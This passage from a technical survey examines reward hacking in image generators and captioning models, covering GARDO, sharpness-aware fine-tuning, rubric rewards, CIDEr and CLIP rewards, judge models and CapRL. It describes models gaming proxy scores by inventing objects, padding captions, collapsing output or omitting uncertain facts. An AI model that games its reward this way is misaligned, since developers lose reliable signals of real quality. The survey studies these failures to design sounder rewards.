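On GenEval, GARDO matched the trained score of the unpenalised run with a much smaller loss on HPSv3, so it did more than stopping that run early would have done. HPSv3 still ended below its starting value of 9.70. When the researchers continued the text-recognition run from 600 to 1,400 steps, the trained score rose to 0.96 and HPSv3 fell to 9.51. The ordinary penalty gave the best HPSv3 scores but much smaller gains on the trained rule, so developers who care more about general quality than about the rule might reasonably choose it.

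GARDO also preserved the aesthetic and ImageReward scores, but these are weaker evidence because the method uses them to select the images it penalises. Both can miss errors. In Hong and colleagues' image pairs, the aesthetic score was higher for the flawed image more often than for the clean one, so GARDO might not penalise images with warped objects.

### Flattening the reward

A reward model is easy to exploit if tiny changes to an image can raise its score a lot. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare this to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels it. They define the sharpness of a reward $r$ at an image $x$ as the largest drop in score within a small distance $\rho$:

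$$S = r(x) - \min_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} r(x + \epsilon)$$

Suppose image A scores 30, and every image close to it scores at least 29. Image B scores 31, but a nearly identical image scores 22. Ordinary training favours B. Kim and Sim instead train on the lowest score among nearby images, which favours A by 29 to 22.

Searching every nearby image would take too long, so the method approximates the search. At each training step, it generates an image, calculates which change to the pixels would lower the score fastest, and makes a small change in that direction. It does the same to the generator's weights. It then updates the generator so that the altered weights and altered pixels together would score higher. If a high score depends on a narrow spike in the reward, the alterations move the image off the spike, so the spike has little effect on the update. The reward model does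 not need retraining.

To test the idea behind the method, researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked sharpness along with two scores that training did not use. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations do not show that sharpness caused the scores to decline, because all three can change together as training proceeds.

Applying the method gives more direct evidence. AlignProp and ReFL are two existing ways of training on a reward's gradient, and these are their results with HPSv2 as the reward:

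| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.90 |

Ordinary AlignProp training raised HPSv2.1 but lowered PickScore, and the flattened reward improved both. However, HPSv2.1 rose by a further 7 points, so ordinary AlignProp may have optimised poorly in this setting. If so, part of the gain on the other scores comes from better optimisation rather than less reward hacking. The gains were small with ReFL, which already worked well, and smaller still on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where PickScore was 22.40 before training, 22.37 after ReFL and 22.41 after ReFL with the flattened reward.

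Like HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward are models of human preference, so they may share its errors. Kim and Sim added a study with 17 human judges but consider it too small for firm conclusions. Their method needs a reward with a gradient, so it doesn't currently suit a detection rule that only passes or fails an image.

### Combining votes with checklists

A single preference score lets a gain in one respect make up for a loss in another. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image, generated after 500 steps of training on HPSv3, that scored highly despite violating details of the prompt. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that this happens even with a very large preference model. They trained a model with 27 billion parameters on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images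 from competing generators. They then used it as the only reward for training FLUX.2-dev, an openly available generator. As training went on, the generator followed prompts less faithfully, though the general look of its images did not get worse.

Training the preference model on more votes helped. With the complete recipe for the first stage of training, described below, the trained generator won 53.7 per cent of comparisons against the original when the preference model had learned from 10,000 votes, 60.7 per cent with 100,000 and 64.2 per cent with all the votes.

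Ban and colleagues added two checklists, which a vision-language model answers for each image. The first has about 18 questions per prompt about requested content. For a mandala with moons and tiny skulls, the questions include whether there are skulls and whether they are tiny. If the skulls are missing, the image automatically fails the second question. The second checklist covers unwanted additions, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background. It applies only to the roughly 3,100 of 10,000 prompts that a language model had classified as strict, because users may well welcome additions to other images, such as flowers in an Impressionist picture of a country road.

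The third addition deals with known hacks. The researchers examined 205 failures of their best model so far and found two recurring problems: unrequested garbled text, and photorealism in place of a requested style such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector for each. The photorealism detector compares the new image with one from the original generator, because it is hard to judge from a single image whether the style has become too photographic.

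The three main scores are put on a common scale, on which zero is average, and added together. If a detector finds a hack, any positive preference score becomes zero, but an image earns nothing for avoiding the hack. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the trained generators did as follows against the original:

| Reward | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Requested content only | 36.6% |
| Preference only | 50.7% |
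| Preference and requested content | 58.9% |
| The same, with unwanted additions penalised on all prompts | 60.5% |
| The same, with unwanted additions penalised on strict prompts only | 64.2% |
| The same, with hack detectors | 63.5% |
| Average of the weights of the last two models | 66.0% |

Each figure is for the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts, so all of them are somewhat too high. GPT-5.4 ranked the last three models in a slightly different order and put them closer together, between 56.1 and 57.2 per cent.

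Ratings from live, blind comparisons by Arena's users are stronger evidence. The averaged model scored 1202, against 1133 for the original, a difference that corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of direct comparisons. But Ban and colleagues work mostly at the company that runs Arena, and the preference model learned from votes on the same site. The ratings therefore show that the generator pleased that site's users, but it may not please other people. The researchers also ran each experiment with only one random seed.

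### Whether penalising known hacks stops new ones

The hack detectors partly achieved their purpose. Clean text accounted for 9 per cent of wins for the model trained with them, against 3 per cent for the model trained without them. But the overall result was no better. The model trained with detectors clearly lost to the original generator on 234 of the 1,000 prompts, compared with 204 for the model trained without them. Both models lost on 92 of the same prompts, so the model with detectors avoided 112 of the other model's losses but lost on 142 prompts where the other did not. Some of this difference could be chance, since two runs with identical rewards would also lose on different prompts. Also, not every loss is due to a hack.

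Earlier steps in the same work are a clearer example of a fix causing a new problem. Training on preferences alone led the generator to omit requested objects. Rewarding requested content fixed many of these omissions, but it also led the generator to add objects that made the content easier to recognise. For example, when a prompt asked for children's toys only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator added a solid wooden horse. Penalising additions on every prompt removed some of this clutter but also harmless background detail, so the researchers restricted the penalty to strict prompts.

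How a detector is used in the reward also matters. When Ban and colleagues gave points for passing the detectors, instead of only cancelling positive preference scores, passing became another proxy to optimise, and the share of comparisons won fell from 63.5 to 52.6 per cent.

A list of known hacks may not carry over to another generator either. Ideogram 4 is known for rendering text well, but training could substantially damage that ability, so the researchers added a text-recognition reward. They saw no clear hacks in the resulting model and wrote no detectors. These experiments don't show that a detector for one hack prevents a different one, and a hack that appears late in training would go unpenalised until someone noticed it.

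GARDO's suspicion value does not depend on a list of hacks, so it could detect a new one, as long as the other reward models score the image lower than the trained reward does.

### What a detection rule leaves out

Of these rewards, those based on text recognition and object detection come closest to being verifiable. The prompt states, for example, which word should be on a sign or how many cups should be on a table, and a program can check the image against it.

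Such a rule can measure a real skill. He and colleagues trained a generator on prompts with one to nine objects and then asked it for ten. The original model produced the right number 1 per cent of the time, the model trained without a penalty 28 per cent, and the one trained with GARDO 38 per cent. Making images more colourful could not have produced these gains.

But the rule covers little else. In the unpenalised GenEval run, the score for correct objects rose from 0.63 to 0.95, while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73 and the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. An image could contain exactly the requested objects and still look bad. A more accurate detector would not fix this, because the rule omits image quality.

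The reward that Ban and colleagues wrote for Ideogram 4 shows how specific such omissions can be. A vision-language model transcribes all the text in the image without seeing the prompt, so it cannot simply read what it expects to find. Each requested phrase then earns

$$0.5 \cdot \text{exact match} + 0.3 \cdot \text{similarity} + 0.2 \cdot \text{share of words found}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a sign with "OPEN DAILY" and the image shows "OPEN DALY". There is no exact match, the similarity is about 0.95 and one of the two words is right, so the image scores roughly 0.39. Correcting the sign would raise the score to 1. Gibberish elsewhere in the image would not lower it, because the formula covers only the requested phrases. The rule does not apply to prompts that ask for no text.

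## Captions rewarded by word overlap, image similarity or a judge's grade

A photograph has no single correct description, so a program can't check a caption the way it can compare the letters on a painted sign with the words someone asked for. Researchers who train captioning models have therefore tried looser scores. In the 2010s they counted the words a caption shared with human-written ones, and around 2022 some of them used CLIP to measure how well it matched the image. Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. More recent work scores captions with a judge model, a general vision-language model prompted to grade outputs.

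### Counting shared words

In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) proposed scoring a caption by how closely it resembles what most people write about the same picture. They observed that the caption closest to a typical human description is often not the one people like best.

CIDEr breaks the caption and each human reference caption into n-grams, which are runs of one to four words. The weight of an n-gram is its share of the caption multiplied by the logarithm of $N/k$, where $N$ is the number of images in the dataset and $k$ is the number whose references contain that n-gram. A word like "a", which occurs with nearly every image, gets a weight close to zero. For each length $n$, the weights form a vector $g^n$, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the caption $c$ and its $m$ references $s_j$:

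$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The final score is the mean over the four lengths.

Suppose the earlier photograph of the dog has only one reference, "A brown dog asleep on a red sofa". Counting only single words keeps the arithmetic short. Suppose also that "a", "on" and "with" occur with every image, "child" with one image in five, and all other words with one in twenty.

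| Caption | Score |
|---|---|
| A dog on a sofa | 0.63 |
| A brown dog asleep on a red sofa with a ball | 0.91 |
| A brown dog asleep on a red sofa with a child | 0.97 |

The photograph contains a ball and no child, yet the caption that mentions a child scores highest. The formula does not use the photograph, so mentioning an object that the references leave out lowers the score even if the photograph shows it. A rare word lowers it more than a common one. More references would help, since one of them might mention the ball, but MSCOCO, the standard dataset of everyday photographs, has only five captions for each training image.

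Vedantam and colleagues expected developers to optimise for their CIDEr score and had noticed that repeating words over a long sentence could raise it. Their revised version, CIDEr-D, therefore caps the credit for repeated n-grams and penalises captions whose length differs from the references. A six-word difference, for example, multiplies the score by 0.61. These changes make it harder to score well with padding, but they don't address invented objects.

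On one test set, CIDEr scores matched human judgements of which of two captions was closer to the consensus 84 per cent of the time. That figure includes easy pairs in which one caption described a different image, where agreement was 99.7 per cent. When both captions were machine-generated and described the same image, as in the comparisons that training relies on, agreement was only 72 per cent.

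### Training on the score

Captioning models originally learned by predicting the next word of human captions. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, trained them directly on CIDEr with reinforcement learning. For each image, the model writes one caption by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities, and another by always taking the most probable word. The second caption is the model's ordinary output, and its score is the baseline subtracted from the random caption's score to determine the update. If the baseline is 1.0, the words of the random caption become more probable when it scores 1.2 and less probable when it scores 0.7.

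The method raised the best CIDEr score on the public MSCOCO test server from 104.9 to 114.7. (Results tables usually multiply CIDEr by 100.) In a separate comparison on a simpler model, three other overlap metrics rose along with CIDEr. The shared increase is weak evidence of better captions, because all four metrics compare the caption with the same references and none uses the image.

### Invented objects

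Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, checked whether the objects in such captions were really in the pictures. Their measure, CHAIR, has one version for objects and one for sentences:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with an invented object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

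It covers 80 kinds of object. An object counts as present if MSCOCO's annotators outlined it in the image or mentioned it in a reference caption.

In one example, a model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. One of the three objects was invented, so $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33, yet the caption had a CIDEr score of 0.87. Another model correctly wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone, and its caption scored 0.54. The longer caption probably shared more words with the references, as in the example with the dog.

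Rohrbach and colleagues then compared five models before and after self-critical training on CIDEr:

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Captions with an invented object, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

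CIDEr rose for every model, while the share of captions with invented objects rose for three, stayed the same for one and fell for one. The three that got worse had the lowest shares beforehand. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly. They also found that models that invent more objects tend to make errors that fit the preceding words better than the image, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli.

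Training a model to write captions that a second network could not tell apart from human ones produced the reverse pattern. CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but so did the share of captions with an invented object, from 10.7 to 8.2 per cent. A developer who looked only at CIDEr would have rejected this model, even though people in earlier evaluations had rated its captions comparable in quality to those of the same model without this objective.

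The table may somewhat overstate the harm from training on CIDEr. Rohrbach and colleagues generated the captions with beam search, which keeps several partial captions and extends the most probable ones. Rennie and colleagues had designed their training for a simpler procedure that chooses one word at a time. The CIDEr-trained Att2In model invented objects in 10.8 per cent of captions with the simpler procedure, compared with 12.2 per cent with beam search.

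CHAIR is useful for checking captions, but it would make a bad reward because a model could get a perfect score by never naming any of the 80 objects it covers.

### Similarity to the image

CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the image itself and needs no reference captions. CLIP turns the image and the caption into vectors, $v$ and $c$, and the score is

$$2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(v, c),\, 0)$$

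A caption that mentions the blue ball can now score higher for it even if no annotator wrote about the ball.

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) replaced CIDEr with CLIP's image-caption similarity score in self-critical training. The captions became more detailed and more specific to their images, but also ungrammatical and repetitive. CLIP was trained only to match images with captions, and "dog sofa red ball floor" identifies a photograph about as well as a proper sentence does, so the score did little to penalize bad grammar.

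To correct the bad grammar, the researchers damaged ordinary captions by repeating, deleting or shuffling words. They added an output to CLIP's text network, trained it to tell the damaged captions from the originals, and included it in the reward. This reduced the problem without new human labels, because bad grammar is easy to produce artificially, but it would not have protected against a fault that nobody had thought of.

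### Two judges with opposite biases

Current captioning models write whole paragraphs, for which word overlap is a poor measure. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) points out that good long captions can differ in wording, order, length and level of detail. A judge model can in principle allow for these differences, and developers can give it instructions in plain language.

Xing, Dong and colleagues (*CapRL*, 2025) used GRPO to train two captioning models this way, as comparisons for their own reward, which is based on answering questions from the caption. One model's judge was UnifiedReward-2.0-qwen-3b, which was trained to grade images and text. The other's was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same general vision-language model that they were training to write captions. Both judges saw the image and one caption, and rated the caption's coverage of the image, detail and accuracy from 1 to 5.

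With UnifiedReward as judge, the captions kept getting shorter until the model wrote only ":description". With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge, they filled up with text unrelated to the image. In one caption of a survey chart, the data is followed by several paragraphs that describe the caption as thorough and list questions it would help to answer. The caption also gets the data wrong, describing the 76 and 82 per cent it gives for the younger age groups as lower than the 51 and 68 per cent it gives for the older ones.

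To measure how informative the captions were, Xing and colleagues used a test called Prism. A language model that cannot see the image answers questions from the caption alone, and the result is the average over eleven sets of questions. Three of the sets appear here beside the average:

| Judge used in training | Average | Charts (ChartQA) | Infographics (InfoVQA) | Mathematics (WeMath) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
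| None (before training) | 39.9 | 65.6 | 40.2 | 54.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 38.4 | 54.9 | 33.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5 | 71.4 | 49.3 | 54.3 |

The score of 38.4 probably comes from a version of the model saved before the final collapse, because a language model could hardly answer more than half of the chart questions from the word "description", and the sample caption from this run is still a full paragraph. The caption omits many of the chart's figures, which fits the large losses on charts and infographics.

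The Qwen2.5-VL-3B run is harder to classify as a failure. Answers based on its captions scored 2.6 points higher on average than answers based on the untrained model's captions. But Prism barely penalizes the irrelevant text in these captions as long as the useful facts are also there. A person reading the captions would probably rate them lower.

Xing and colleagues trace the two failures to opposite biases in the judges. UnifiedReward favours short captions because it was trained on many text-to-image captions, which are usually short and name only the main objects, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B favours long ones. The prompts are unlikely to explain the difference, because they are the same except for how the judge should write its score.

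GRPO magnifies small differences in score, so even a slight bias in the judge's grades can make captions longer or shorter. Suppose four captions of one image are equally good and have 40, 80, 120 and 160 words, and the judge's grade rises by 0.01 for every 40 words. The advantages are then −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the update makes the two longer captions more probable. If the grade instead falls by 0.01 for every 40 words, the update favors the two shorter captions. Real grades are coarser and noisier, but a consistent bias still pushes length in one direction over thousands of groups.

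A preference for short captions does not fully explain the output ":description", which describes nothing. Extremal Goodhart is one possible explanation. UnifiedReward learned from short but real captions, so its grades for an output with no content may be close to arbitrary.

### A stronger judge and shorter captions

The judges in *CapRL* had only about 3 billion parameters, so a more capable judge might have avoided these failures. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports two runs in which Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, a much stronger model, gave each caption a single grade from 0 to 10. The researchers first trained the captioning model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, to imitate captions written by Gemini, then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images, with eight captions for each. The judge saw the image and the new caption in both runs, and in one it also saw a reference caption by Gemini, which the prompt described as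 possibly incomplete or mistaken.

In both runs, the reward rose quickly and the captions became much shorter, though they did not collapse. The researchers counted errors on 160 further images with human-written captions. The policy had partly learned to avoid mistakes by saying less. Invented details became rarer, but missing facts became more common, especially in the run without a reference caption.

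Gemini also did the counting on these 160 images, so the test could share errors with the reward. In a check of about 300 of its labels, human experts found 87 per cent correct. Its counts of missing facts are the less certain ones, since they had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with those of GPT-5.2, against 0.54 for invented details. However, a public captioning benchmark supports the same conclusion. It reports F1 scores, which combine how accurate a caption's details are with how many of the relevant details it includes:

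| Training | Average | Objects | Number of objects | Camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 81.2 | 44.1 | 63.8 |
| Judge with a reference caption | 67.9 | 79.8 | 37.0 | 66.3 |
| Judge without a reference caption | 65.8 | 74.8 | 31.1 | 67.3 |

The largest loss was in counting objects, which the model was already not good at. The models did improve on camera angle and on general questions about images. Their average on the general questions rose from 58.2 to 61.3 with a reference caption and to 60.1 without one, which recovered part of what they had lost in the earlier imitation training.

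In these runs the judge may simply have done what the prompt asked. Both prompts list coverage among the criteria, but they also contain the instruction to penalise hallucination more than omission. Suppose the judge deducts $h$ points for an invented detail and $m$ points for a missing one, and the captioning model has a probability $p$ of being right about some detail. Mentioning it costs $(1-p)h$ points on average, and leaving it out costs $pm$. Mentioning the detail is then the better choice only if

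$$p > \frac{h}{h+m}$$

If the reward penalises an invented detail three times as heavily as an omitted one, the model should leave out any detail it is less than 75 per cent sure of. Details that models often get wrong, such as the number of people in a crowd, would be among the first left out.

This may also explain why the run without a reference caption did worse. The judge can check an invented detail because it appears in the caption, but to detect an omission it has to infer what the caption should have contained. If it misses half of the omissions, the effective value of $m$ is halved, and the threshold in the example rises from 75 to 86 per cent. The researchers had Gemini assess one set of captions with and without human references. With them, it found 0.80 missing facts and 1.52 invented details per image, compared with 0.44 and 0.97 without them. The references therefore helped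 with both kinds of error, though somewhat more with omissions.

Whether this trade is bad again depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred correct captions and others preferred complete ones. A developer can't see this choice in a single grade, because the grade rises whether a caption has become more accurate or merely more cautious.

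### Whether judges or grades are at fault

Xing and colleagues conclude from their two runs that rewards from vision-language judges are "fundamentally unreliable". The runs failed in opposite ways, which partly supports this conclusion. A developer can't correct a judge's bias with a fixed rule about length without first finding out which way the bias goes, and another judge may need the opposite rule. The decline under a much stronger judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* also suggests that using a more capable judge is not enough to make the reward reliable.

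But two small judges are weak evidence about judges in general, and their task was poorly designed. Each had to combine coverage, detail and accuracy into a single score on a five-point scale. The prompt also asked for a comparative evaluation, although it contained only one caption. With so few possible scores, many captions of different quality will tie, and the score differences among the rest may have little to do with the image.

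*ClaimDiff-RL* more directly tests whether the form of grading is to blame. It kept the same judge, images, starting model and training settings, but had the judge check individual differences between the caption and the reference instead of grading the whole caption. One version of this reward raised the average F1 score from 69.5 to 71.5, and another left it almost unchanged at 69.3. Both scored higher than either single-grade run. This is strong evidence that the way a judge is used matters, and it counts against the word "fundamentally". Hong and colleagues' work on image generators supports the same conclusion, since their 7-billion-parameter model was fairly accurate when asked one narrow question about artefacts.

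The problem also occurs without overall grades. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CCCaption* that when captions were rewarded for answering questions, their correctness fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

Neither *CapRL* nor *ClaimDiff-RL* shows how a small judge would do with the narrower task of checking separate claims. Xing and colleagues did not give their 3-billion-parameter judges this task in *CapRL*, and the successful checks in *ClaimDiff-RL* all came from Gemini. A judge may need both a suitable task and enough ability to see what is in the image.

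## Captions rewarded for answering questions about the image

Captions can also be rewarded for being useful. In *CapRL*, a language model that cannot see the image answers multiple-choice questions about it from the caption, and the reward is the share of correct answers. Xing and colleagues call this reward verifiable because every question has a recorded answer.

### From caption to reward

The captioning model, which starts out as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, receives an image and an instruction to describe it. It does not see the questions. For each caption it writes, a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads the caption and picks an answer to one question at a time. If $L$ is the text-only model, $c$ the caption and $a_m$ the recorded answer to question $q_m$, the reward is

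$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[L(c, \mathrm{shuffle}(q_{m_k})) = a_{m_k}\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The $N$ questions are drawn at random, with replacement, from those written for the image. Training uses GRPO with a KL penalty.

The shuffle puts the options in a new random order each time because language models often favour an option for its position. If the correct answer always came first, a model that tended to choose the first option would make every caption seem informative. With only one draw per caption, the order still adds noise to the reward. Training with one draw produced a captioning model that averaged 47.3 on five of the Prism question sets, compared with 48.4 for four draws. Eight draws brought no further gain.

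The text-only model's prompt includes an instruction to rely strictly on the caption and an extra option for questions the caption cannot answer. In one of the prompt's examples, a child waves a British flag and the question is about the flag's colour. The right choice is the extra option, although almost anyone would know the answer. This should stop general knowledge and lucky guesses from earning points for a vague caption, as long as such a small model follows the instruction.

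Take the dog photograph again. The short caption is "A brown dog asleep on a red sofa", and the long one adds the blue ball and a child who isn't there. With four invented questions, each drawn once, the rewards are:

| Question | Recorded answer | Short caption | Long caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the sofa? | Red | Correct | Correct |
| What is the dog doing? | Sleeping | Correct | Correct |
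| Which toy is near the sofa? | A ball | Cannot answer | Correct |
| What colour is the toy? | Blue | Cannot answer | Correct |
| **Reward** | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The long caption gets full marks despite the invented child, because none of the questions are about people. Suppose a fifth question asks how many people are visible, and the recorded answer is "none". The long caption now leads to one wrong answer and scores 0.8. The short caption's score falls to 0.4, because it doesn't mention people and the text-only model can't answer the new question from it.

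Unlike a judge that penalises inventions more heavily than omissions, CapRL's reward gives errors and omissions the same score of zero. The captioning model therefore has a reason to include any detail that has some chance of being right.

### Choosing the questions

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger vision-language model, wrote five questions with answers for each image. Some questions are easy to answer without the image. "What is the dog sleeping on?" is one of them if the options are a sofa, a cloud, a river and a chimney, and it could reward a caption that never mentions the sofa. A filter therefore keeps a question $q$ only if a vision-language model $V$ answers it correctly with the image $I$ and incorrectly without it:

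$$V(q, I) = a \quad \text{and} \quad V(q) \neq a$$

Because the model's answer to the same question can vary, the researchers sampled four answers per question, reshuffling the options each time. They kept the questions with high accuracy when the model was given the image and low accuracy when it was not. This left about 75,000 images.

To test the filter, Xing and colleagues trained one captioning model on 20,000 examples with discarded questions and another on 20,000 with retained ones. The first scored 1.1 points lower on average. They attribute the modest difference to the strictness of the filter, which also discards questions that give very little away.

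The filter can't guarantee that the recorded answers are right. A model wrote them, and the filter only checks that a smaller model from the same family gives the same answers. If both models misread a chart in the same way, the question passes the filter and the captioning model is rewarded for repeating the mistake.

That smaller model is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model that training starts from. The surviving questions are therefore mostly ones the captioning model could already answer from the image, so the reward probably trains it to write down what it can already recognize. This may be why so few questions are enough. With one question for each of 20,000 images, the average on the five Prism sets rose from 40.6 to 48.0, and with three per image it reached only 48.5. Because the captioning model cannot predict which detail a question will concern, it does best to describe as much as possible,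 however many questions there are.

### New questions and new models

After the full training run, the captions' average score on all eleven Prism sets had risen from 39.9 to 48.3, equal to that of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model 24 times larger. The score rose from 40.2 to 64.8 on infographics and from 65.6 to 80.5 on charts, but the score on one of the mathematics sets hardly changed (22.6 to 23.4).

Prism closely resembles the training reward, and its answering model is a fine-tuned version of the one that computed the reward. The result still shows that the captions remain useful for questions outside the training set, which would be unlikely if the captioning model had only learned quirks of its training questions. But Prism can't detect faults that make captions worse for human readers without affecting the answering model's answers.

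Xing and colleagues obtained more independent evidence by training new vision-language models on the captions. They joined a 3-billion-parameter language model to a vision encoder and trained the combination in three stages, using the captions in the second. The trained models then answered questions from twelve benchmarks directly from the images rather than from captions.

To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, the researchers took two existing datasets of about a million captioned images each, ShareGPT4V and DenseFusion, and replaced only the captions:

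| Images | Captions | Average on twelve benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No caption stage | None | 55.5 |
| ShareGPT4V | Original | 56.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | CapRL | 58.7 |
| DenseFusion | Original | 57.1 |
| DenseFusion | CapRL | 59.9 |

CapRL's captions improved the average by 2.0 and 2.8 points, but the gains were uneven. On the DenseFusion images, the score for infographics rose from 49.4 to 55.0, while the score on a mathematics benchmark barely changed (44.6 to 44.7) and the score on a general benchmark fell slightly (62.5 to 62.3).

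This is good evidence that the captions carry more usable information. However, the comparison controls for the images but not the amount of text, so some of the gain could come from longer captions. A model can also learn a fact from an awkward sentence, so the benchmarks provide little evidence of how well the captions read.

### The same model under other measures

Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested the released CapRL-3B model in *BalCapRL*, which presents a competing method. They used three existing benchmarks. CaptionQA is a question-answering test like Prism. DCScore breaks a caption into separate statements and uses a human reference to assess how correct and complete they are. CapArena compares captions in pairs to see which is preferred.

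| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | CapRL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| CaptionQA | 70.0 | 82.6 |
| DCScore | 43.3 | 48.6 |
| CapArena | −34.0 | −50.6 |
| Average length | 131 | 403 |

The captions became much more useful for answering questions, and their higher DCScore suggests they also contained more correct information. Yet they did worse than the untrained model's captions in CapArena's paired comparisons and were three times as long. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower CapArena score to excessive length and poorer fluency, which they trace to a reward based only on question answering.

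CapArena measures human preferences only indirectly. Ye and colleagues list it among evaluations that use AI models as judges, and such judges can have biases about length. But CapRL was not trained to optimise for this judge, and when an automatic judge with access to a reference ranked whole models, its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human preferences.

Their own combined measure, which covers correctness, completeness and writing quality, gives a milder verdict. CapRL-3B scored 47.4 on it and the untrained model 46.2. (The paper's results table prints this change as −1.2, but the two scores give +1.2.)

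One of their examples is a photograph of a carved pumpkin with a single triangular eye and a wide smile. CapRL-3B's caption describes it under ten numbered headings. It mentions hair or a hat that is probably paper or cardboard, and a slip of paper with the number 4 that might belong to a shopping basket. Neither detail is in the human description. The untrained model's caption also has mistakes, such as a statement that the mouth is not visible, but it is much shorter. A few chosen examples can't show how common such errors are.

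Ye and colleagues also tested both models on ten general vision benchmarks, in which the models look at the image directly. The average score barely changed, from 72.6 before CapRL training to 72.3 after. This fits the idea that training affected what the model writes down more than what it can see.

### Why exact answers were not enough

Comparing two answer options leaves almost no room for error, so the divergence must come from somewhere else in the reward. Suppose a share $s$ of the possible questions concern some detail, and the captioning model has a probability $p$ of being right about it. If the text-only model declines to answer whenever the caption is silent, including the detail raises the expected reward by

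$$s \cdot p$$

Adding a detail to the caption never lowers the expected reward. If 2 per cent of questions concern a detail and the model has a 30 per cent chance of getting it right, including it adds 0.006. Suppose a reader gains 1 point from a true detail, loses 1 from a false one and loses 0.1 for the time spent reading either. For this reader, the same detail has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 − 0.1, or −0.5. The reward therefore favours including a detail that the reader would be better off without.

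The reward does not favor concise captions, because extra text lowers the reward only if it confuses the text-only model. It does not favor fluent captions either, since that model can find the words "red sofa" in a clumsy list as easily as in a good sentence. Each image has at most five questions, so most statements in a caption of several hundred words go unchecked, and false ones among them do not lower the reward. The KL penalty does not correct these omissions, because it limits only the distance from the starting model.

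The same trouble can arise with a reward that checks a caption's separate claims. Ye and colleagues trained a model with their own reward of this kind, then repeated the run without the part that scored writing quality. The average caption length rose from 203 to 375 and the CapArena score fell from −12.0 to −51.0, while the CaptionQA score improved slightly, from 75.0 to 76.3. The removed part also limited length, so this experiment can't separate the effect of clumsy writing from that of length.

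The evidence on falsehoods in image captions is less clear. In a later paper, Xing and colleagues report results on HAT, a captioning benchmark that tests for hallucination. Training raised coverage from 59.3 to 73.7 and factuality from 79.3 to 80.5, so the captions did not become less accurate overall. But if roughly a fifth of the statements are still wrong and a caption contains three times as many statements, it also contains about three times as many false ones.

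How much this matters again depends on how the caption is used. Long, clumsy captions with more facts may suit a search index or a training set, but a blind person listening to one could not tell which details were guesses.

### Timestamps and a length limit for video

Xing and colleagues extended the method to video in *CapRL++* (June 2026). Their captioning model, Qwen3-VL-4B, trains first on images and then on about 20,000 short clips, most of them under 30 seconds. Some of the questions about the clips ask what happens, and others ask when, such as the time at which a man first opens a blue door. The reward has three parts:

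$$R = R_{\text{answers}} + \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{length}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Half of the format reward is the share of timestamps that are valid, for example because they don't end before they start. The other half requires the events to be in chronological order. A caption with invented times in the right order would get full marks for format, so only the questions check whether the times are true.

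The length reward is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. Without it, captions kept growing during training, and more than 30 per cent were cut off at the maximum length. Adding the reward kept captions at a stable length, and they did about as well on several video benchmarks. It does little to encourage brevity below 2,048 tokens, since a caption of 400 words, about as long as CapRL-3B's, would normally still earn the full reward.

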